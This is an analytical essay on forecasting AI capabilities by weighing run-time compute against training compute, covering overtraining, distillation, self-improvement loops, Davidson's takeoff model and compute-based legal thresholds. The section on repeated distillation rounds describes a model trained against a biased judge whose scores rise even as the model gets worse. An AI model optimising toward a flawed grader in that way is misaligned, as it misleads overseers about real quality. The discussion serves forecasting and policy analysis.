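- For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for running models. It inferred the run-time figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, treating all of the cost of sales as compute.
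- Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

However, research and development covers much more than T, because it includes experiments and abandoned models. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are a small fraction of the total. The median estimate is 12% for the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI's share as similar. If 12% of OpenAI's $4 billion in research spending went to final runs, they cost about $0.5 billion, and running models cost nearly four times as much. If all of that spending counts as training, training cost about twice as much as running models.

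Rapid growth distorts the comparison in the other direction. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. Suppose a company growing at that rate trains each model in one year and serves it the next, and splits each model's lifetime spending as the rule recommends for r = 1.4. In any year, it would spend 5.6 times as much on training as on serving, because the training is for next year's much larger demand.

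On either reading, the OpenAI figures are consistent with Erdil's claim that neither kind of spending should exceed the other by a factor of ten. This is a loose test, because any r between 0.1 and 10 would pass it and companies also set their research budgets according to what investors will fund. The figures are much too crude to distinguish an exchange rate of 1 from one of 2.

### Smaller models and more data

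Overtraining is the most familiar way to save run-time compute. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion, or about 860. (The paper that collects these examples calls 290 a multiple of the recommended ratio. It is the ratio itself, and about 14 times the recommended 20.)

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, by Nikhil Sardana and colleagues, turned this practice into a calculation by finding the model size that minimises lifetime compute for a fixed pretraining loss. Lifetime compute is 6ND + 2NQ, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the number of tokens the model reads and writes in use. No formula gives the best N directly, so Sardana and colleagues found it numerically.

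In the paper's main example, a developer plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens with it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on enough extra data to match its quality saves 17% of total compute. The smaller model uses about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in training and 2.8 × 10^22 in use, so the developer again spends similar amounts on each. The saving grows with demand. For a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%.

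These savings are modest because quality is held fixed and the range of overtraining is short. The researcher Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the size that minimises training compute could never match that larger model's quality, however much data it was trained on. To test very long training, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at up to 1,000 for larger ones. They reported no evidence of such a minimum size.

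But a model's loss can keep falling with more data even if the model is below the critical size, too small to ever match a larger one. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss of a model with N parameters can never fall below E + A / N^α, and this floor can be higher than a larger model's loss. With the original exponents, a model smaller than about a tenth of the size that minimises training compute can't match the loss of a model of that size, however much data it is trained on. The experiments also showed that formulas fitted to ordinary training runs overestimate how much extra data helps in very long ones, so overtraining probably can't make models as small as the original formula implies.

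### Planning for many attempts

Sardana and colleagues assumed that a model answers each request once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, published in April 2026, asks which model to train if users will draw k answers and count a success when any one of them is right. Its combined scaling law adds a term for k to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

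Here "loss" is the average negative logarithm of coverage on a task, and G and γ are constants fitted to data. The developer has a fixed compute budget of 6ND for training and another of 2Nk per token of the answer for running the model. Halving the number of parameters, N, therefore lets the developer double both the training data, D, and the number of attempts, k.

The effect on the best model size follows from setting the derivative with respect to N to zero:

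α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β + γ × G / k^γ

The left side is what the developer loses by making the model slightly smaller, and the right side is what it gains from more data and more attempts. The ordinary Chinchilla calculation has no k term. Adding one makes the right side larger, so the best model is smaller and trains on more data. This reason for overtraining differs from Sardana's because the equation doesn't include the number of customers. The result applies even to a model that will answer only a few questions, as long as each one gets many attempts.

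The paper also fits coverage directly, by assuming that a problem's chance of success on one try follows a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) whose mean and spread depend on the pretraining loss. In both versions, the recommended amount of training data is far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and it is higher with the direct fit.

Nicholas Roberts and colleagues fitted these laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They trained 21 of the models themselves because existing collections contained too few heavily overtrained ones. When they fitted the laws to the other 85 models and predicted the results for those 21, the average relative error was 2.8% for the loss version and 8.4% for the coverage version.

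They then compared overtrained models with conventional ones at equal training and run-time budgets. The clearest comparison is on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage:

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Attempts within the run-time budget | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | About 3,100 | About 27 | 49.9% |
| 455 million | About 21 | About 2 | 27.3% |

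The overtrained models won on all eight tasks, although some of those wins mean little. On a set of easy science questions, coverage was 0.14% for the overtrained model and 0.07% for the conventional one. For five tasks, the conventional model had 901 million parameters, which at this budget left only about five training tokens per parameter. That is too little data even by the usual standard, which made the model easier to beat.

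Earlier research had found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. Fine-tuning the models on three of the tasks did reduce the recommended amount of overtraining, but an overtrained model still performed best on each.

The paper's recommendation to train a smaller model for longer is good advice when a reliable verifier picks out the right answer. Someone who wants the last word of a passage can't use 27 guesses without knowing which is correct. If a voting system picks the answer and stops improving after a few dozen samples, increasing the number of samples, k, would stop helping much earlier than the formula predicts.

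The form of the loss equation may also exaggerate how far models can shrink. In the equation, a given number of attempts reduces loss by the same amount at every model size, but the small Pythia models gained nothing from 10,000 attempts at contest problems. The paper's forecasts extend to training runs of 10^25 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude beyond its largest experiment, so the direction of the result is much better supported than the exact ratios.

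### Training a model on the results of search

Distillation can save more run-time compute than shrinking the model alone, because it can also remove some of the search or reasoning. The developer runs a model at length on many problems, then trains a model to produce the results directly.

AlphaGo Zero learned through a loop of this kind, which Ord describes in his essay for Forethought. The program played 25,000 games against itself, running a tree search before every move. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to the choices the search had made, and its estimates of who would win closer to the actual results. The improved network guided the next set of searches, making them stronger, and the loop repeated.

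AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days of training. By the end, its network could play at about the level of a professional without any search.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind distilled Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search, into a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They used Stockfish to evaluate about 15 billion possible moves for a twentieth of a second each, which amounts to some 24 years of computing on one processor, and trained the transformer to predict the evaluations. With 270 million parameters and no search, the transformer reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. Because the developers had run the searches beforehand to produce training data, choosing a move during play took only one prediction per legal option.

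When DeepSeek released R1, it used distillation to train smaller open models to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them chains of reasoning. On the AIME maths contest, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 55.5%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the smaller model needs about a fifth as much compute per token. The savings come from the model's smaller size, since it still writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

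DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn the same skill without imitating R1. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on the AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on R1's worked solutions. The training compute figure for the second result excludes the compute used to produce R1, so it understates what a developer would need to reach the same score from scratch.

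### Could developers repeat the loop?

Ord suggests that language-model developers might improve their models the way AlphaGo Zero improved. They would start with an ordinary model such as GPT-4o and amplify it by letting it reason at length. They would then train a new model to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, amplify that model, and repeat. Each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run. Ord considers this a plausible form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps increase its own general abilities.

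AlphaGo Zero is an encouraging precedent. After 36 hours of training, it played better than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. Parts of the loop also work for language models. While developing R1, DeepSeek generated many answers with a partly trained version, kept the correct ones and used them to retrain the original base model. Reinforcement learning on checked answers does something similar in small steps.

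It is less clear that each round would leave room for another. Amplification by repeated sampling works by finding answers that the model gives only occasionally. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the larger models more reliable but hardly raised the share of puzzles they solved within 16 tries, so sampling 16 answers from the improved model would add less than before. Further progress requires the model to find solutions it almost never produced, which happened on some hard puzzles.

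Repeated rounds also depend on the judge. The rules of Go determine who won, but a person or a model has to score an essay or a business plan, and those scores may be biased. In the earlier example, where guesses centre on 10, the correct answer is 11 and the judge favours 12, the guess it picks from four lands near 11. A new model trained on those picks would be about right on average, but another round with the same judge would push its guesses past 11 towards 12. The developer would see the judge's scores rise in every round, including the rounds that made the model worse.

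Ord adds that the process might also fail because it plateaus quickly, requires models with rapidly growing numbers of parameters, takes too long per round, or needs years of engineering. Even AlphaGo Zero reached a point where its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting its own search. Rapid improvement looks most plausible in maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. For work without such checks, it is safer to expect one or two useful rounds than a thousand.

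Developers might instead have models reason at length to write new training data for a larger pretraining run. Ord proposes generating proofs and programs and adding the ones that pass checks to the training set. For essays, a model could write many drafts, edit them over several rounds and keep only the best. This would help developers if good text is scarcer than compute, even if they did it only once.

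### From expensive results to cheap ones

Developers can find out what a model can do with a very large run-time budget, then use distillation to get the same ability with much less compute per question. Suppose a model needs 10^17 FLOP of reasoning to answer a certain kind of question well. The developer generates a million such answers, which takes 10^23 FLOP, and trains the model to give comparable answers with 10^15 FLOP each. Training on these short answers adds only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP per pass. Each later question saves almost 10^17 FLOP, so the developer recovers the compute after about a million questions.

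If generating the examples accounts for most of the extra compute and the new model uses much less compute to run, the developer generally breaks even after the new model has answered about as many questions as there were examples. For a popular service, a million questions is a small number. Developers who are short of chips have another reason to distil because, as Ord points out, a model that needs 100 times as much compute per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same hardware.

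Matching o3's best ARC-AGI-1 score went from expensive to cheap within a year, but this doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Better pretraining and reasoning methods, cheaper chips and more efficient serving also lower the cost. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of computing capacity therefore grew about 1.8-fold, without models needing to reason more briefly.

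McFadyen and colleagues found that token use held steady from one generation of models to the next, which suggests that models have not been learning to skip the reasoning on hard problems. Laboratories may be using distillation mainly to make smaller models more capable, or using whatever they save to attempt harder problems.

A developer who wants a proof of a particular theorem only needs to produce it once, so it makes sense to use a great deal of run-time compute and no extra training. But people will repeat some tasks millions of times, such as fixing ordinary software bugs. Once a model has done such a task, even at great expense, developers have a strong reason to train one that can do it for less.

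## How would a forecast use a curve in place of one number?

If run-time compute can replace some training compute, a forecaster can estimate a date in several ways. They can fix a run-time budget and find how much training compute a model needs at that budget to reach the threshold. They can also convert both kinds of compute into one effective total. The most complete method is to keep the whole iso-capability curve, which shows the combinations of training and run-time compute that reach the threshold, and estimate when developers' budgets will first include a point on it.

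We can test all of these on the earlier invented example, a threshold of 70% on some set of engineering problems. Three models barely reached it. The large one used 10^26 FLOP in training and 10^14 per task, the medium one 10^25 and 10^15, and the small one 10^24 and 10^17. Suppose a developer can now use 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^15 per task, and that these amounts grow by 0.7 and 0.5 OOM a year (about fivefold and threefold). A forecaster who had studied only models that answer at once, with 10^14 FLOP per task, would estimate that the threshold requires 10^26 FLOP of training and is 2.9 years away.

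### Fixing the run-time budget

For a threshold about professional work, the obvious budget is what the professional costs. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy gives a price for compute in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a 2023 study of how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative. An Nvidia A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 10^14 FLOP per second, so a dollar bought roughly 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. At that price, the budget for a worker who costs $50 an hour would be 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP per hour of work. Cotra's transformative model, at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, would cost $100 per subjective hour.

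This method needs the least data. The forecaster tests models trained with different amounts of compute, gives each the same run-time compute per task, and extends the trend in performance to the threshold. In the example, with 10^15 FLOP per task, the forecast is that reaching the threshold will take 10^25 FLOP of training compute and happen in 1.4 years.

The answer holds only for the wage and compute price used to calculate it. If compute gets ten times cheaper, the same wage buys one more OOM of run-time compute. At an exchange rate of 1.4 OOMs of run-time compute per OOM of training compute, that lowers the training requirement by 0.7 OOM, even without better algorithms. At the same rate, the difference in wages between a $15 worker and a $500 lawyer is equivalent to about 1 OOM of training compute.

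A forecast that assumes a fixed budget per task also misses capabilities that people would pay more to get. In the example, a customer willing to use 10^17 FLOP per task could reach the threshold today with the small model. A human wage is a sensible limit on spending for bookkeeping, but people would pay more for a proof of a famous conjecture or a break-in to a government network.

### Adding the two kinds of compute together

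If the exchange rate r is constant, a forecaster can write

effective total, in OOMs = log T + log(i / i₀) / r

where T is training compute, i is run-time compute per task and i₀ is the usual run-time budget. Ord's rule of thumb has this form, with 0.7 in place of 1/r. Davidson expressed Jones's Hex results in a similar way, with playing strength depending on T^0.55 × i^0.45, which implies an exchange rate of 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.2.

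This method is attractive because an existing forecast needs hardly any changes. The forecaster keeps the old requirement but treats progress towards it as a little faster. With r = 1.4 and a usual budget of 10^14 FLOP, the threshold is 26, based on the large model. The developer's total is 24.7 today and grows by 1.06 a year, so it reaches the threshold in 1.2 years.

But the medium and small models have totals of 25.7 and 26.1, although all three models perform equally well. The errors arise because the true exchange rate in the example is 1 on one part of the curve and 2 on the other. Errors of 0.3 OOM are tolerable, but there is a worse one at the end of the span. The example assumed that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP never reaches 70%, yet with 10^20 FLOP per task its total would be 27.3, higher than that of any model that passes. A forecaster can prevent this by adding a minimum training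 compute, but must then estimate two numbers for each threshold as well as an exchange rate.

### Keeping the whole curve

After t years, the developer in the example can afford 24 + 0.7t OOMs of training compute and 15 + 0.5t OOMs of run-time compute per task. Between the small and medium models, the curve requires 17 − 2 × 0.7t OOMs per task. The developer can first afford this when 15 + 0.5t = 17 − 1.4t, or t = 1.05. It would then reach the threshold with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training and 3 × 10^15 FLOP per task, a combination that a forecast based on either fixed requirement would not have included.

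| Method | Assumption | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Single requirement | Models answer at once, with 10^14 FLOP per task | 2.9 |
| Fixed run-time budget | 10^15 FLOP per task | 1.4 |
| Effective total | Exchange rate of 1.4 everywhere | 1.2 |
| Whole curve | Both budgets grow | 1.05 |
| Fixed run-time budget | 10^17 FLOP per task | 0 |

Estimating the whole curve would require far more data than anyone has for professional work. A researcher would need models built with the same methods but different amounts of training compute, and would have to run each one on those tasks at several run-time budgets. Jones did this for Hex. For language models, the nearest equivalent is Ruiloba Portilla's grid of training and token bands, but each cell of that grid contains different models.

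The calculation also treats the two budgets as separate, although the same chips can be used for training and for running the AI. If a developer has C FLOP in total and wants to do n tasks, the limit is T + n × i ≤ C, where T is training compute and i is run-time compute per task. For a single demonstration, n is 1 and i can be very large, but it can't be for a product with a billion daily users. A forecaster who uses the whole curve therefore has to say how many tasks the AI must do, because the forecast date depends on that number.

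### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson had to decide how to treat the exchange between training and run-time compute in a forecast. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Its model extends Cotra's biological anchors with an economic simulation in which AI gradually takes over AI research.

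Progress in the model depends on "effective compute", the physical FLOP in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. Unlike the effective total above, this excludes run-time compute. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform every cognitive task needs 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute in training than AI able to perform 20% of them, though anything from 1 to 8 seemed plausible.

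David Schneider-Joseph's review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, discusses the full report's section "Trading off runtime compute and training compute" and quotes Davidson's summary of the evidence. According to Davidson, experiments typically supported trading one kind of compute for the other over at least a few orders of magnitude, but no further without additional tricks, while a theoretical argument seemed to support the trade more or less indefinitely.

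Schneider-Joseph saw no conflict between the two. In his theoretical analysis, training and run-time compute could be exchanged over at most about 3 orders of magnitude. This is close to the 2 to 3 orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson got by combining techniques, though their figure comes from a survey of mostly small experiments.

The version of the takeoff model that Schneider-Joseph reviewed had an option for trading training compute for run-time compute, but Davidson had left it off. Schneider-Joseph rated this a high-severity problem. The model's outputs were very sensitive to the setting, and he thought there was a strong case that developers would make the trade, so he recommended turning the option on with reasonable values.

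The review doesn't give the size of the effect, but two features of the model probably explain the sensitivity. First, Davidson notes that by the time developers can train AI that performs every task, they usually have enough compute to run tens of billions of copies. If the model lets them trade training compute for run-time compute, they could use that capacity earlier by giving less thoroughly trained AI far more compute per task. Second, once AI does part of the research, it speeds up improvements in chips and software, so reaching partial automation a year early also brings later milestones forward.

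Davidson's published summary describes a model that does include "the possibility we could leverage enormous amounts of runtime compute". Davidson may have changed the setting after the review. The summary gives a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, compared with 2053 in Cotra's forecast, with the same distribution over training requirements. It attributes the difference to run-time compute, higher spending on the largest training run, and faster research through automation. If all three make the date earlier, run-time compute accounts for at most ten years.

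The exchange could change the length of the transition as well as its date. If it lowered the training requirement for the easiest and hardest tasks by the same amount, both milestones would move together. But it seems more likely to help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check. If those tasks are mostly in the first 20%, the transition would start much sooner but end only a little sooner, so it would take longer.

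In an appendix, Davidson uses Jones's result to ask whether AI systems could keep improving their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose each round of research has 1,000 FLOP, half for training the AI researchers and half for running them, and that one round doubles the efficiency of both. The developer could then train equally good researchers with 250 FLOP and run them with the other 750, getting three times as much research done as before. Keeping the even split would instead produce more capable researchers, who at an exchange rate of 1 would do four times as much research as before. Being able to trade the two kinds of compute therefore makes runaway improvement more likely in this calculation, although Davidson stresses that the rate comes from a toy environment.

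Schneider-Joseph also wrote that he wouldn't have been shocked if a new chain-of-thought trick had pushed AI "over the finish line" within a few years, and he doubted that standard measures of algorithmic efficiency could capture such an advance. His comment has aged well, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024.

### What an order of magnitude is worth in years

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 0.7 OOMs a year, so lowering the training requirement by 1 OOM brings the forecast date forward by 1 / 0.7 = 1.4 years, and lowering it by 3 OOMs brings it forward by 4.3 years. Across the confidence interval, the first figure ranges from 1.3 to 1.7 years and the second from 3.9 to 5.0 years.

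The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Suppose the largest runs grow fivefold a year from that point, and some threshold requires 10^30 FLOP of training at typical 2025 run-time budgets.

| Training OOMs replaced | Training requirement | Extra run-time compute at a rate of 1 | Extra run-time compute at a rate of 2 | Date reached |
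|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^30 FLOP | None | None | Early 2030 |
| 1 | 10^29 FLOP | 10 times | 100 times | Late 2028 |
| 2 | 10^28 FLOP | 100 times | 10,000 times | Spring 2027 |
| 3 | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 times | 1 million times | End of 2025 |

The date in the bottom row has already passed. If run-time compute could really replace 3 OOMs of training compute for this threshold, a developer with enough run-time compute could have reached it a year ago, yet the forecaster would still be predicting it for 2030. There is little evidence for savings beyond 1 OOM, so late 2028 is a much safer estimate than 2025.

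Each OOM will be worth more time if training compute grows more slowly, which it may soon do. Part of its growth has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the longest to reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and 1 OOM would be worth 1.8 years. Developers could compensate by using more chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that training and run-time compute can both keep growing exponentially until 2030, unless something like a loss of investor confidence or a shortage of chips or energy intervenes.

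### When run-time budgets grow too

The table treats extra run-time compute as something a developer either has or lacks. In fact the supply grows every year. If the budget per task grows by b OOMs a year and training compute by a, progress towards the threshold is

speed = a + b / r

for as long as the exchange lasts. The value of b depends on how fast the world adds chips, and on how many tasks compete for them.

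*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates 3.4-fold annual growth in the number of tokens the world's chips could generate with a model of fixed size. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) gives a more recent, lower figure for chip sales. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so 2.5 is probably the better figure for forecasts. But better serving methods get more work out of each chip. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that capacity for running agents grew almost twice as much as raw computing capacity.

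If the number of tasks stays the same, budgets per task grow 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOM. At an exchange rate of 1.4, this adds 0.28 OOM to the yearly speed, raising it from 0.7 to 0.98. The threshold in the example then falls in late 2028 instead of early 2030. By then, run-time compute would have replaced 0.95 OOM of training, which is about as much as the evidence supports. If budgets grew 3.4-fold a year, the threshold would fall in the summer of 2028, but run-time compute would have to replace 1.16 OOMs of training.

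The number of tasks will change. Epoch AI's proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. That growth reflects both more tasks and more tokens per task, and nobody has separated the two. If supply falls short, prices will rise, and Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch to cheaper, smaller models while others pay more for the best. The average budget per task might then shrink even as the largest budgets grow. A forecast of when someone will first reach a threshold should therefore use the largest budgets.

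Some of these budgets are growing very fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports this rate for the company's own researchers, with their use valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A budget per task that doubled monthly would grow 25-fold in under five months, enough to replace 1 OOM of training at a rate of 1.4. The actual budget per task must be growing more slowly, because part of the increase comes from researchers handing over more tasks. If run-time compute can replace only 1 OOM of training, even monthly doubling can't bring the example's threshold earlier than late 2028. If it can replace 3, the threshold would fall in mid-2026. When budgets grow this fast, the date depends mostly on how many OOMs of training run-time compute can replace, which researchers have measured least.

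### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, a gain of 0.78 OOM. Adding this to the growth in physical compute roughly doubles the growth rate, to about 1.48 OOMs a year. The example's threshold of 10^30 FLOP, measured with mid-2025 algorithms, would then be reached in autumn 2027.

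When training progresses faster, replacing some of it with run-time compute saves less time. At 1.48 OOMs a year, replacing 1 OOM of training saves eight months instead of 1.4 years, and replacing 3 saves two years instead of 4.3. A developer who can't afford the extra run-time compute doesn't have to wait long for better training to make it unnecessary.

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

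The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it covers all training compute, not just pretraining. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the statement is about "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

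Even with that exception, the figures are a problem for anyone who dates thresholds by the largest training run. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2026. Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than a twenty-fifth of that, a difference of at least 1.4 OOMs, or two years of growth in training compute. Sixfold algorithmic progress would allow a developer to match Grok 4 a year later with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The new Claude models did better than match it, so either their algorithms improved faster than sixfold or something else helped, such as more compute per task. (Grok 4 may also have used its training compute poorly.)

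These explanations are hard to tell apart, and a forecaster could easily count the same gain twice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* infers efficiency from benchmark scores. If a reasoning model scores higher than an older model with the same training compute, the method may attribute the whole improvement to algorithms, even though some of it comes from longer answers. A forecaster who then added growth in run-time budgets separately would predict too early a date. To avoid this, researchers would have to compare old and new models at the same run-time budget.

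Algorithms may also help large training runs more than small ones, in which case replacing training compute with run-time compute would lose some of that benefit. Schneider-Joseph cites scaling results for transformers and for LSTMs, an older type of network. Above a certain size, 1 OOM of training compute for a transformer was worth 1.18 OOMs for an LSTM. Cutting a transformer's training compute by 3 OOMs would therefore be equivalent to cutting an LSTM's by about 3.5. The effect is small over that range, but Schneider-Joseph calculated that between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP it would make the transformer about 150 times more valuable than a fixed multiplier implies.

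### One costly demonstration and wide use

Davidson's report distinguishes between AI that can readily perform a task and AI that could readily automate it. Automation also requires enough run-time compute in the world to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson mostly set aside the cost per task, reasoning that compute was already cheap enough to run something like a human brain for $10 an hour. But if a developer makes up for less training by using 100 times as much run-time compute, that cost rises to $1,000 an hour. Davidson acknowledged in a footnote that AI might be very expensive to run when it first manages a valuable task, in which case it would be more useful to track when automation becomes profitable.

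*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two more years of chip production would be enough to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. By Ord's reasoning about limited hardware, if each task took 100 times the compute, the same chips could run only hundreds of thousands to a few million agents on the best models. That would be plenty for a few research laboratories, but not enough to replace the world's accountants.

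Price hardly ever limits a single demonstration. At Davidson's price, 10^25 FLOP of run-time compute costs about $28 million, which a large company could pay to settle an important question. That much compute is 100 million times (8 OOMs) the small model's budget in the invented example. No method of trading run-time compute for training compute works over anything like that range, so the limit is usually the method's span, the verifier or the time available.

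The delay between a demonstration and wide use depends on how quickly the cost falls. If the only change is more chips, a hundredfold increase in capacity takes five years at 2.5-fold growth a year and 3.8 years at 3.4-fold. But developers can also train better models and distil the results of expensive runs into models that are cheap to run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction takes between eight months and two years. The high rates come from benchmarks that a model can finish quickly, so they may not apply to long professional tasks.

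A forecast therefore needs one date for when AI can first do a task and another for when it is affordable enough for wide use. Substituting run-time compute for training compute moves the first date much more than the second. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that causes a tenfold rise in economic growth, which requires wide use, so expensive reasoning brings it forward only indirectly, by speeding up research or revealing capabilities that developers can distil. For finding a new proof or a serious software vulnerability, the first date matters because one success is enough.

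### Small beside the uncertainty, large near the threshold

Ignoring the exchange between training and run-time compute is easiest to justify in forecasts like Cotra's. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over 22 orders of magnitude, from 10^23 to 10^45 FLOP, and the largest training run so far is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The chance that developers have already passed the requirement is 17%. Lowering every requirement by one order of magnitude raises it to 21%. A different assumption about how much feedback a model needs during training, or about how efficient the brain is, could change the probability far more.

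Suppose another forecaster studies a narrower threshold, and evidence from existing models places the training requirement between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP at ordinary run-time budgets. If the forecaster spreads probability evenly across those 2 OOMs, the chance that developers have already passed the requirement is 35%. The same shift of 1 OOM raises that chance to 85%.

Davidson's transition from 20% to full automation lies between these cases. A shift of 3 OOMs would be small compared with the uncertainty in the transition's starting point, but it is three-quarters of the 4 OOMs between the two milestones. If developers could use the exchange only for the hardest tasks, the shift would remove most of that gap.

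If a threshold seems close, a forecaster can check part of the answer by running the best available model with 10 or 100 times the usual budget. In AISI's hacking tests, the best recent models could reliably complete tasks of about 2 hours with a smaller token budget and about 14 hours with a larger one. A forecaster who set the threshold at one working day and tested at the smaller budget would have predicted a future date for a capability the models already had.

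## Do legal thresholds on training compute still identify the most capable systems?

Lawmakers have also relied on a single training-compute figure, in their case to decide which AI models need extra safety rules.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Applies above | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
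| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Report to the federal government |

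*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and so classifies it as a model with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the resulting duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

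The California law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer toward its compute threshold, but only companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework. New York will use the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

None of these laws imposes duties based on run-time compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found this for the EU Act and the executive order.

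### How the EU counts

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
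| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses | Training a parent model that the new model learns from by distillation |
| | Training reward models, and experiments that only teach the researchers something |

Under this rule, the compute a reasoning model uses to write chains of thought during reinforcement learning should count toward the threshold, although it is technically run-time compute. Nothing users do with the finished model counts.

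The exclusion for distillation can leave out most of the compute behind a model's abilities. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. If those examples averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 of the compute DeepSeek had used to train R1.

### A first filter

A training-compute figure is useful because a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute to within 30% before the main pretraining run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that large amounts of compute are easy to detect and that few companies make the chips.

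The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore determines which models the Commission looks at first, but doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

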